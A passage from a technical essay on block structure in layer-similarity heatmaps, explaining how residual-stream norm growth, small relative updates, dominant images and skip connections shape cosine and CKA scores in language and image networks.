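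Cosine similarity does not depend on vector norm, which some papers overlook. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* subtracts each layer's average vector before computing cosines and gives the growing norm as the reason. The subtraction does remove the shared offset, but cosines need no correction for norm. The Gemma paper uses only cosines to compare each layer's arrangement of 171 emotion vectors with the arrangement at layer 31. The score falls from 0.998 to 0.949 near the output, and the paper attributes this to a drop in the average norm from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43. Shrinking every direction by the same factor would have left the score unchanged, so some directions must have changed more than others.

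Norm growth affects the heatmap in two other ways. First, a layer output of a given size changes the residual stream's direction less when the stream's norm is larger, so relative update size (the norm of the layer's output divided by the norm of the stream it is added to) matters. Second, norms can grow faster for some tokens than for others, which changes how much each token counts in CKA.

### A null model without stages

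A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, so that the network can add the layer's output to it. To see what this addition alone does to a heatmap, suppose that every layer does the same thing: it writes a vector at right angles to the token's initial vector and to everything that earlier layers wrote. Let $S$ be the sum of what the network adds between states $i$ and $j$. Then $h^{(j)} = h^{(i)} + S$, and since $h^{(i)}\cdot S = 0$,

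$$\cos\big(h^{(i)},h^{(j)}\big) = \frac{\lVert h^{(i)}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert} = \frac{\lVert h^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two layers is the ratio of their norms. For CKA, we need stronger assumptions. The activations and the updates must be isotropic (equally variable in every direction), every feature of the update must be uncorrelated with every feature of the stream, and there must be many more tokens than features. If each of $d$ features has variance $a^2$ in the earlier layer and the update adds variance $s^2$, then $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top X$ both equal $na^2$ times the identity matrix, and $Y^\top Y$ equals $n(a^2+s^2)$ times the identity. The formula for linear CKA gives

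$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(na^2)^2\,d}{na^2\sqrt d\;\cdot\; n(a^2+s^2)\sqrt d} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+s^2},$$

which is the square of the norm ratio.

Now take eight successive states with norms 1, 2, 4, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 8.6 and 17. The null model gives these cosines.

| Norm | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
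| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 4.1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1 |

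The third to sixth states form a bright square. Scores within it are at least 0.93, and scores between its states and those outside are at most 0.50. With CKA, these limits become 0.87 and 0.25, so the edges look even sharper. Yet all the layers do the same kind of computation. The relative update size is about 1.7 outside the square and 0.22 inside it. Each layer inside the square still adds a vector of length 0.9, about half the length of the first layer's update.

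For a single token, the null model also predicts that the cosine between two distant layers equals the product of the cosines between adjacent layers from one to the other. In the table, 0.50 × 0.50 gives 0.25 for the first and third states. A score above the product suggests that later layers partly cancel earlier updates, and a score below it suggests that the layers keep adding updates in the same direction.

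Real streams are far from isotropic, and this can raise CKA well above the null value. Suppose half of a layer's variance lies in one direction and the other half is spread over 100 other directions. An update with the same total variance as the layer, spread over those 100 directions, increases the norm by a factor of √2. The isotropic formula gives a CKA of 0.5, but the actual score is 0.96 because the update doesn't change the dominant direction, which contributes most of the score.

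### Growth that gives a band and growth that gives an edge

If the norm grows by the same factor $g$ at every layer, the null cosine between layers $i$ and $j$ is $g^{-|i-j|}$. It depends only on how far apart the layers are, so the heatmap has a diagonal band of constant width and no block edges. At 4.5% growth per layer, the cosine is 0.96 for adjacent layers and 0.64 for layers ten apart. A block edge in the null model requires $g$ to change. Since $g = \sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the relative update size, such an edge marks only a change in $r$.

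The norm need not grow exponentially. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that write independent vectors of equal length. Their squared lengths add, so the norm after $L$ layers is proportional to $\sqrt L$, and a new layer would have to write a vector about $\sqrt L$ times as long as the others to overwrite the stream. The null cosine between layers $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{i/j}$ for $i<j$. It stays above 0.9 for two more layers starting from layer 10, and for eleven more starting from layer 50. The band of high similarity therefore widens towards the output, and the corner of the heatmap for the last layers can look like a block although every layer writes the same amount. This corner has no true edge, but a coarse colour scale could make one appear.

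### Small updates at any angle

The right angle is a special case of a formula that Nicolini (2026), in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, derived for any update. Let $\rho$ be the norm of everything added between two layers, divided by the norm of the stream at the earlier one, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the two. Then

$$\cos\big(h^{(i)},h^{(j)}\big) = \frac{1+\rho\cos\phi}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2+2\rho\cos\phi}} \;\approx\; 1-\tfrac12\rho^2\sin^2\phi ,$$

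where the approximation holds for small $\rho$. At 90 degrees the exact form reduces to the ratio of norms. At 0 degrees it equals 1 for any $\rho$, since an update along the stream only lengthens it. Because the loss depends on the square of $\rho$, an update a tenth as long as the stream lowers the cosine by at most about 0.005.

Nicolini then derived a matching expansion for CKA, in the April 2026 article that also has the Qwen heatmaps. Let $X$ be the centered activations of the earlier layer, $K$ their Gram matrix and $S$ the centered update. The later layer's Gram matrix is

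$$K + \big(XS^\top + SX^\top\big) + SS^\top .$$

For a small update, the bracket is normally much larger than the last term. Let $Q$ be the size of the bracket relative to $K$ (both as Frobenius norms), and let $\Psi$ be the angle between the bracket and $K$ when each is flattened into a vector. Then

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,Q^2\sin^2\Psi .$$

If the bracket is proportional to $K$, it only rescales the Gram matrix, so CKA does not change. In the isotropic null model, $Q^2 = 2\rho^2$ and $\Psi$ is 90 degrees, so CKA is about $\rho^2$ below 1, twice as far below as the cosine is.

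The expansion assumes that the total update between the two layers is small, which is a stronger condition than each step being small. For example, if thirty layers each add an orthogonal vector a fifth as long as the current stream, the total update is 1.5 times as long as the starting state. The approximation therefore works better for neighbouring layers than for the most distant layers in a wide block.

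Nicolini tested the expansion on 200 random inputs with 32 features, adding independent noise of increasing strength, and its predictions closely matched the measured CKA. Nicolini had not yet measured $Q$ on the real layers of Qwen3.6-27B and listed this as a future experiment. That small updates explain the model's block is therefore a plausible prediction. This explanation also fits poorly with the label "reasoning module", because Nicolini describes middle layers with small updates as "not deciding much", and neither formula distinguishes layers that reason from layers where little happens.

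### Norms and update sizes in trained models

Exponential growth was already known in older models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Most of the other models they examined also had long stretches of exponential growth. Their favoured guess is that the growth is useful because layer normalization rescales the stream before each layer reads it. This makes the size of an old feature hard to determine from a layer's input, so the feature is hard to cancel but easy to outweigh with a larger one. They also found that the attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that GPT2-XL learned much of the growth.

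In Gemma 2 27B, the reported norms imply growth of about 11% per layer up to layer 12, 10% from there to layer 31, and 4% from layer 31 to layer 42. The arrangement of emotion vectors barely changes from layer 27 to layer 40, a range that includes most of the slow-growth layers, which is consistent with the null model. But the null model fits the earlier layers badly. The norm grows almost sixfold between layers 12 and 31, which gives a null cosine of 0.17, while the emotion arrangements at these depths score about 0.90. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which compares averages over many stories and gives high scores even to distant layers. The word embeddings, before any layer has run, score 0.88 against layer 31.

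Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made the most direct measurements of relative update size in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They recorded the norms of each layer's output and of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The relative size was fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for the attention sublayers. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

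Under the null model, such a profile produces a bright square that begins near the middle and ends shortly before the output, roughly where many published blocks appear. The profile comes partly from the architecture. Each layer normalizes its input, so at the start of training all sublayers write vectors of about the same length, and these vectors become smaller relative to the stream as it grows. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages this. This account explains a gradual decline better than a sharp drop.

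The drop is also smaller in other models. In the Qwen 3 family, later layers kept a steadier share, and in the 32B model the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

### Whether layers write at right angles

The null model assumes that updates are orthogonal to the residual stream and to one another. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that updates are nearly orthogonal to the stream in the middle layers of some networks. It also finds that updates in later layers point increasingly along the stream and shrink relative to it. Both trends make late layers look alike.

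In Llama 3.1 70B, the angle changes at the same depth as the size. Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine between a layer's output and the stream was briefly positive, then negative through most of the first half of the model, which they interpret as layers erasing existing features. Near the middle, the cosine turned positive again, so later layers strengthened existing features. This counts against the pure null model, in which only the size changes. A block edge at that depth would coincide with a change in how layers write to the stream, though not necessarily in what they compute.

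Norm growth alone also doesn't determine how similar neighbouring layers are. Growth of 4.5% per layer could come from an orthogonal update 30% as long as the stream, which gives neighbours a cosine of 0.96, or from an update 4.5% as long and parallel to the stream, which gives a cosine of 1. Heimersheim and Turner calculated how fast the stream in GPT2-XL would grow if sublayer outputs were uncorrelated with it. The real growth was much faster, so the outputs must point partly along the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theory of how signals grow through transformers, assumes no such correlation in one derivation but then reports that correlations do occur.

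The second condition, that layers do not overwrite one another, fails in some models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart wrote vectors that were mostly orthogonal or positively related. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not have the pattern.

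A cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random vectors with 4,096 features would almost never reach even −0.1. It was still unusual when Patrawala and colleagues compared it with pairs of vectors drawn independently from each layer's real outputs. The effect was absent early in training and appeared later. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer responds to the first.

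In a simple example, negative cosines between consecutive updates change the heatmap only modestly. Suppose ten layers each add a vector a fifth as long as the initial stream. If all the vectors are orthogonal, the first and last states have a cosine of 0.85. If each vector instead has a cosine of −0.2 with the one before, the cosine between the two states rises to 0.89. The ratio of the two states' norms still gives the right cosine, provided the accumulated update stays orthogonal to the starting state, but adding up individual update sizes does not.

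Cancellation matters more for interpreting the heatmap. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. They did not test this idea, but they found that the second layer fully reverses some directions and reinforces others. If one layer writes something useful and the next erases part of it, the stream may end up close to where it began. Two layers inside a bright block can therefore do substantial computation that their similarity score barely reflects.

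Image networks can depart from the null model in the opposite direction. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) found that in trained ResNets, an input's successive states lie at roughly equal distances along a line. If each step is as long as the initial vector and at right angles to it, states 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.95, while states 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.999. The late layers form a bright region because they keep moving the input in the same direction, even though every layer moves it equally far.

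### Tokens whose norms grow at different rates

When token norms grow at different rates, CKA can fall even though no token changes direction. In the four-input example, every centered input has a cosine of 1 between layers X and Y, but the CKA between the layers is only 0.857. If layer Y placed A and B ten times as far from the center as layer X does, instead of twice as far, CKA would fall to 0.71. A token whose norm grows much faster than the rest eventually becomes an outlier like the one in the previous section.

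Cosine heatmaps are safer when researchers average the cosine over tokens, because each token then counts equally. Nicolini instead defines a single cosine for all tokens together, so a token whose vectors are ten times as long as another's in both layers counts a hundred times as much.

Unequal growth does occur in GPT2-XL, where the marker at the start of each text grew enormously in the first layers and then stopped following the general trend, so Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found a different contrast in a vision transformer. Its class token, an extra token used for the final classification, passed through the first half of the network mostly through the skip connections, while the layers contributed much more to the tokens for image patches. In the second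 half, this reversed. Under the null model, a heatmap of the class token alone would therefore be brightest in the first half and a heatmap of the patches in the second, and a single heatmap of all tokens would mix the two patterns.

### Changing how the network adds

Researchers can test the effect of skip connections by removing or altering them and comparing the heatmaps. Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the skip connections missing from a single block of layers. The CKA heatmap split in two at that block, with high scores between layers on the same side and very low scores between layers on opposite sides. Accuracy fell by about 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The similarity between early and late layers in an ordinary vision transformer therefore depends on the skip connections.

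*All are Worth Words* (2022) varied how an image-generating transformer brings early states into later layers. When the network added the early states to the later ones, or used no long connections, neighbouring blocks had similar representations, and blocks 6 to 11 formed one bright group. When it concatenated the early and later states and applied a learned linear map, even neighbouring blocks had low CKA, because the map can rotate and stretch the whole running sum instead of only adding to it.

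The position of the normalization also affects the heatmap. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes the input to each layer and lets the norm of the sum grow. Post-LN normalizes the sum after every addition, which prevents this growth. *Mix-LN* (2024) trained small language models of both kinds, with 130 million parameters in the Pre-LN case, and measured the angles between layers. The deep layers became highly similar with Pre-LN, whereas with Post-LN the first few layers were the most similar and layers became more distinct with depth. If blocks only reflected the stages of language processing, changing where the model normalizes should not shift the similar layers from deep to early.

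*DepthBench* (2026) extends the comparison to newer designs. Pre-LN and four related schemes gave smooth maps in which representations became broadly similar across depth. Hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several that the network learns to mix, gave larger angles and an uneven pattern. Attention residuals, which let a layer take a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, did the same.

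### Small updates as a finding about the network

The heatmap can still largely be defended, because small relative updates are a fact about the network. A block that comes from small updates is a real feature of the states, unlike one that comes from too few samples, and it shows which layers change the direction of the residual stream least. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links the same norm growth to poor use of depth. In its controlled experiments with Pre-LN models, deeper networks had higher variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively.

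But common thresholds for a small change are loose. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers as "idle" when neighbouring states have a cosine above 0.95, which in one case picks out layers 23 to 28. If a layer's update is orthogonal to the stream, a cosine of 0.95 means that the update is a third as long as the stream. Five such updates in a row would lower the cosine between the first and last states to 0.77. Calling these layers idle requires evidence about what happens when they are removed.

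It is also unclear how much the growing norm contributes to weak late layers. *Mix-LN* calls Pre-LN the root cause. One proposed remedy, LayerNorm scaling, divides the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$ to slow the growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it and found no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its depth. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more, with or without the scaling. The use of later layers therefore seems to depend on training as well as on the arithmetic of the running sum, and slowing the norm's growth does not necessarily make those layers contribute more.

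The reply supports the claim that layers in a block change the stream little, but calling the block a stage is a claim about the kind of computation its layers do. A small update can determine the output if it lies in a direction that later layers or the final readout amplify. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the network makes much smaller relative updates than the first. Yet when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half, the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers.

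## Experiments on image networks: removing components, removing images, retraining

Small image networks take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them, and can test an explanation of a block by changing one thing and remaking the heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues began this work in the 2020 paper that first described block structure. They trained ResNets of 25 sizes on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each size. The deep networks had 32 to 164 layers. The wide ones had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels (the filters that a layer applies). For CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 classes instead of ten, they added networks with 218 and 224 layers, because blocks appeared only at greater depth on that dataset.

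### Blocks in networks that are large for their data

The heatmaps of the smaller networks showed the checkerboard pattern that skip connections produce. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the later layers. Its size and position varied with the random seed.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none when trained on the full dataset. They concluded that blocks arise in networks that are large relative to their training set. Such networks still classified well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.5% with 32 layers to 94.4% with 164, and making a 38-layer network ten times wider raised it from 93.8% to 95.7%.

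When Nguyen and colleagues removed the skip connections from the wide networks, blocks still appeared, so the running sum that these connections create cannot fully explain the blocks. They could not repeat this test with very deep networks, which perform poorly without skip connections. Small samples do not explain the blocks either, because the scores came from an unbiased estimator of HSIC, averaged over batches of 256 test images in ten passes through the test set.

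The blocks also differed between training runs. In small networks, corresponding layers from two runs were about as similar as the heatmap of a single network would suggest. In large networks, this was true only outside the block. Inside it, the representations from two runs were highly dissimilar, even though both networks had a block and shared the same architecture. Large networks therefore appeared to reliably develop a block, but with arbitrary contents.

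### Removing the first component

Because linear CKA favours directions with high variance, Nguyen and colleagues examined each layer's first principal component, the direction with the most variance. In networks with a block, this component accounted for most of the variance in the block's layers, while in networks without one it accounted for only a small share in every layer. They then plotted the squared cosine between the first components of each pair of layers. In the networks with blocks, this map resembled the CKA heatmap.

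Deleting the first component from every layer and recomputing CKA made the block nearly disappear. The same deletion hardly changed the heatmaps of smaller networks, so deleting a component does not always lower the measured similarity between layers.

The test identifies the part of the activations that makes the block bright, but it doesn't show that the block's layers do nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that similar proportions of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, were active inside and outside the block. Each layer in the block therefore still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input.

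In a May 2021 summary, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the layers in a block may refine the representation less efficiently than expected, partly because deleting some of these layers did not hurt performance. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) interprets the 2020 result differently, suggesting that neighbouring layers in large networks may perform closely related computations. The component test gives little support to that view, since a dominant direction can pass through many layers regardless of what else those layers compute.

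### The images behind the component

To find out what the dominant component encodes, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured where each test image falls along it. Most images had small values, but those of a small group were orders of magnitude larger than the median. Layers 250 and 500 of a ResNet-164 had the same extreme images. (The numbering runs past 164 because it includes every intermediate step, such as the states before and after each normalization.)

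These dominant images looked alike. In one training run of ResNet-164 they all had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, the dominant images shared clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images with the highest values differed from layer to layer.

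In the next experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the images used for the heatmap. They ranked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by their value on the first component at layer 300 and left out the most extreme. Leaving out 10% (1,000 images) erased the block in all three runs of ResNet-164 that they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% (100 images) was enough.

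Leaving out the images with the most extreme values shrinks any component, but this effect is too small to explain why the block vanishes. If the values along the component followed a bell curve, leaving out the most extreme 10% of images would remove about 38% of its variance. A component that held 80% of the total variance would still hold about 71% of what remained, easily enough to keep CKA close to 1. The block can vanish only if a small group of images accounts for most of the component's variance.

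A small group of images can dominate the similarity score between two layers if its activations are large enough, just as one token among 512 can. Suppose 1% of the images have activation vectors 20 times as long as the rest, all pointing the same way, while the other images vary evenly over 100 directions. The 1% then account for 80% of the variance, and if the same images form this group in two layers, the layers' similarity score is above 0.999.

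Blocks also differ between seeds because a different small group of images can dominate each run. With the same numbers, if blue images form the dominant 1% in one run and white images in another, the first components of the two runs are almost unrelated, with a squared cosine of about 0.0001. CKA between the runs is then below 0.01, even if both networks arrange the remaining 98% of the images identically. Like the high score within one run, this low score gives little information about most of the images.

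### Solid colours

Visual resemblance is weak evidence that background colour is responsible, because images with blue backgrounds might share something else, such as aeroplanes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made artificial images with no objects, each filled entirely with the colour of a photograph's top left pixel.

In the ResNet-164 whose dominant images were blue, solid blue pictures produced even larger activations than the photographs that supplied the colour, while solid white pictures produced much smaller ones. The pattern reversed in the run whose dominant images were white. Green did not produce strong activations in either network. A Patch Camelyon network responded the same way to solid pink. Colour alone can therefore produce the large activations, and the seed determines which colour does so.

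### Changing the evaluation data

If dominant images cause the block, the heatmap should depend on whether the evaluation data contain such images. Nguyen and colleagues computed heatmaps for networks trained on CIFAR-10 using other datasets. The blocks persisted on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but was collected in the same way. On Patch Camelyon, the same networks' heatmaps looked very different.

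The block persists on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so it does not depend on the objects that the network learned to recognize. The change on Patch Camelyon is harder to interpret, because a network might really process tissue images differently from photographs. Still, this change and the effect of removing images suggest that a heatmap should come with a description of the inputs used to make it.

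### Linear, cosine and RBF kernels

CKA can use kernels (measures of similarity between inputs) other than the dot product. The cosine kernel does not depend on the length of the activation vectors. The RBF kernel equals $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The table uses invented numbers to show how dominant images affect each kernel. Its two dominant images have activations of length 50 and 80 in the same direction, its ordinary images have activations of length 1, and $\sigma$ is 1.

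| Pair of images | Dot product | Cosine | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dominant images | 4,000 | 1 | about 0 |
| One dominant and one ordinary, at right angles | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Two ordinary images, 60 degrees apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

With the dot product, the dominant pair outweighs everything else. The cosine divides the images into two groups, each similar within itself. With the RBF kernel, each dominant image is isolated, even from other dominant images, because their different lengths place them far apart. Nguyen and colleagues found these three patterns in the kernel matrices of real layers.

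All the kernels tested were sensitive to dominant images, but the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks. The choice of kernel made little difference to the heatmaps of small networks but a large difference to those of wide and deep ones. Removing the dominant images eliminated this difference, and no large block remained under any kernel, including RBF kernels with six different values of $\sigma$.

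Switching to the cosine kernel therefore solves only part of the problem, because it removes the effect of length but not the effect of the number of dominant images. In one batch of 128 images, a 38-layer network ten times the usual width had 14 dominant images, while ResNet-164 had only 2. If the average directions of the dominant and remaining images are equally far apart in both networks, the difference between the groups contributes about six times as much variance in the wide network. A cosine heatmap should therefore be easier to distort when the dominant group is large.

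### Blocks during training

In a ResNet-110, the first principal component began to explain most of the variance in the layers after about 30 training steps, well within the first epoch (one complete pass through the training images). Some structure was visible in the heatmap after the first of 300 epochs, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20.

The contents of the block kept changing for much longer. Nguyen and colleagues compared earlier versions of the network with the final one and found that the representations inside the block were very different, especially during the first half of training. The dominant images changed too. In a ResNet-164, one image that was dominant at the end of training did not have unusually large activations at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations also differed greatly from the final ones.

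Two heatmaps of the same network can therefore look almost identical even when different images dominate them, so a similar position and shape is weak evidence that two blocks have the same content. The early start also suggests that the seed matters through both the initial weights and the order of the training images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to both.

### Training without a dominant component

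Removing images shows what makes the block bright, but not whether the network needs the large activations. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training networks with a penalty on the first component. For each penalized layer, they added this term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\max\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}-0.2,\;0\right).$$

The fraction is the first component's share of the variance in the layer's centered activations $X$ for one batch. The penalty is zero while the fraction is at most 20%, then grows in proportion to the excess at a rate set by $\alpha$. The 20% threshold was chosen after looking at networks without blocks.

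Finding the first principal component exactly at every step would be slow, so they kept a running estimate of its direction. Each training step multiplied the estimate by $X^\top X$, which turns it towards the direction of greatest variance, and then rescaled it to length 1. To save more time, they penalized only the ReLU layers in the last two thirds of the network, where blocks usually appear.

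The blocks disappeared, and accuracy did not fall. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0 | 75.2 |
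| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5 | 81.1 |

Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all 14 reported comparisons. The gains were 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.4 points in the other two settings. The penalty adds a hyperparameter, $\alpha$, and Nguyen and colleagues tried three values of it, which may account for part of the smaller gains. They warn against concluding that blocks harm accuracy, because any change to training may affect the network in other ways. The safer conclusion is that these networks can reach the same accuracy without a block.

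Several ordinary training methods had similar effects:

- Colour augmentation changes the brightness, contrast and hue of training images at random and sometimes drops a colour channel. It reduced the blocks in large networks, as one would expect if background colour produces them.
- Shake-Shake regularization gives the network parallel branches and mixes their outputs with random weights during training. It eliminated the block at every size tested, though it also changes the architecture.
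- Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other data, weakened the blocks but left visible ones in the largest networks.
- Training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 also weakened them, especially in deep networks.

Different training runs also produced more similar representations when they used the penalty, Shake-Shake or transfer learning. This fits the earlier explanation of the differences between seeds, because CKA can reflect what the runs have in common if no arbitrary group of images dominates it.

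### Heatmaps made to order

Davari and colleagues asked a more general question, whether one can change a network's heatmap at will and keep its behaviour. They started with a trained network and continued training it on two goals at once. The first was to reproduce the original network's outputs. The second was to match a heatmap of their choice:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{outputs}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}-T_{ij}\big).$$

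$M_{ij}$ is the current CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the target value. The function $\ln\cosh$ behaves like half the squared error when the error is small and like the absolute error when it is large. The weight $\lambda$ started at 500. It was multiplied by 0.8 whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a set tolerance, to protect the outputs, and otherwise divided by 0.8 to push the heatmap closer to the target.

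For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, 30 epochs of this training gave the following results.

| Target heatmap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% |
| A drawing (Christmas tree, goblin, carrot, bow and arrow, or sword) | 85.3% to 85.7% |

The drawings were recognizable in the final heatmaps. In the three cases that Davari and colleagues tested, the networks also behaved much like the original on corrupted images. The original averaged 66.0% on these images, and the networks trained to make layers similar or dissimilar averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

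They then applied the method to block structure. Wide versions of ResNet-34 had blocks and the normal-width version did not, so the normal-width network's heatmap served as the target. After 15 epochs, the blocks were gone and the heatmaps were nearly identical to the target. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new heatmaps still resembled those of the normal-width network on Patch Camelyon images, which the networks had not been trained on. The method also worked on VGG, another convolutional architecture.

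In some cases, changing the heatmap by further training lowered accuracy more. A small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.5% when all its layers were made similar, but to 85.2% when they were made dissimilar. The skip connections may be the reason, since they make neighbouring states alike. For one version of RBF CKA, making all layers of the convolutional network dissimilar lowered accuracy to 81.7%. A network's function therefore seems to restrict its heatmap somewhat, or at least to make some heatmaps hard to reach by further training.

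To see how training had produced the new heatmaps, Davari and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar. Part of a single class had moved far away from all the other images. They had not set up the training procedure to do this, but it had exploited the same weakness that their theorem describes.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimized synthetic datasets, rather than networks, until they scored as highly similar to recordings of brain activity. The datasets often reached high CKA by matching only the top principal components, while components with less variance, which may carry information needed for the task, remained poorly matched.

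### What made-to-order heatmaps prove

The experiments of Davari and colleagues show that a network's behaviour does not determine its heatmap. Networks with nearly the same accuracy, trained to give the same outputs, can have heatmaps that show a block, no block or a picture of a carrot. We therefore cannot infer from the heatmap alone that a network must have a certain division of labour between its layers to perform as it does.

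These results do not prove that the heatmaps of ordinary networks are misleading. Ordinary training doesn't reward a particular heatmap, so it may seldom reach the unusual solutions that Davari and colleagues found. The manipulation also changed the networks' weights, so a wide ResNet that lost its block may well compute the same answers in a different way than it did before. Each heatmap could then accurately describe its own network.

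Davari and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, but they advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded pretrained models. They also recommend using several measures together.

The evidence that ordinary blocks can mislead comes from Nguyen and colleagues. Their networks developed dominant images under standard training, which did not target the heatmap. The resulting block disappears when a particular 10% of the images are left out, so a reader who takes it to describe how the network processes images in general would be wrong about at least 90% of them.

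### Real statistics of the data

Nguyen and colleagues attribute blocks to "real and simple dataset statistics such as background color", not to measurement error. They were trying to explain why a component that passes through so many layers, as a meaningful signal would, also changes with every seed, as noise would. In their account, each network picks up a different statistic.

Work on how networks train supports this view. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) studies small groups of CIFAR-10 images that share a strong feature but have different labels. For example, a bright blue background usually means that the picture shows a plane, but it also occurs with birds and other classes. Early in training, a network cannot tell a bird from a plane, but it can detect sky, and guessing "plane" whenever there is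 sky lowers its error quickly. Training therefore amplifies the sky feature, whereas it would shrink pure noise, which doesn't help to predict the label.

Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this account by passing a plain sky-coloured picture through a ResNet-18 at successive points in training. The norm of the picture's features grew rapidly at first. The network's prediction then swung between "plane" and other classes, and the norm slowly declined as the network learned to rely on other features. This result explains why a solid colour might produce large activations, but it does not explain the whole block, because they did not measure similarity between layers, and the dominant images in Nguyen and colleagues' networks were still dominant at the end of training.

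The phrase "real statistics" can also suggest too much. Blue backgrounds are in the data and the network responds to them, but the accuracy figures show that it does not need to respond so strongly, and with a different seed it would have favoured white. The block reflects a real property of a minority of images, which the network has exaggerated. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that blocks are artefacts, but it does not support the claim that they are processing stages.

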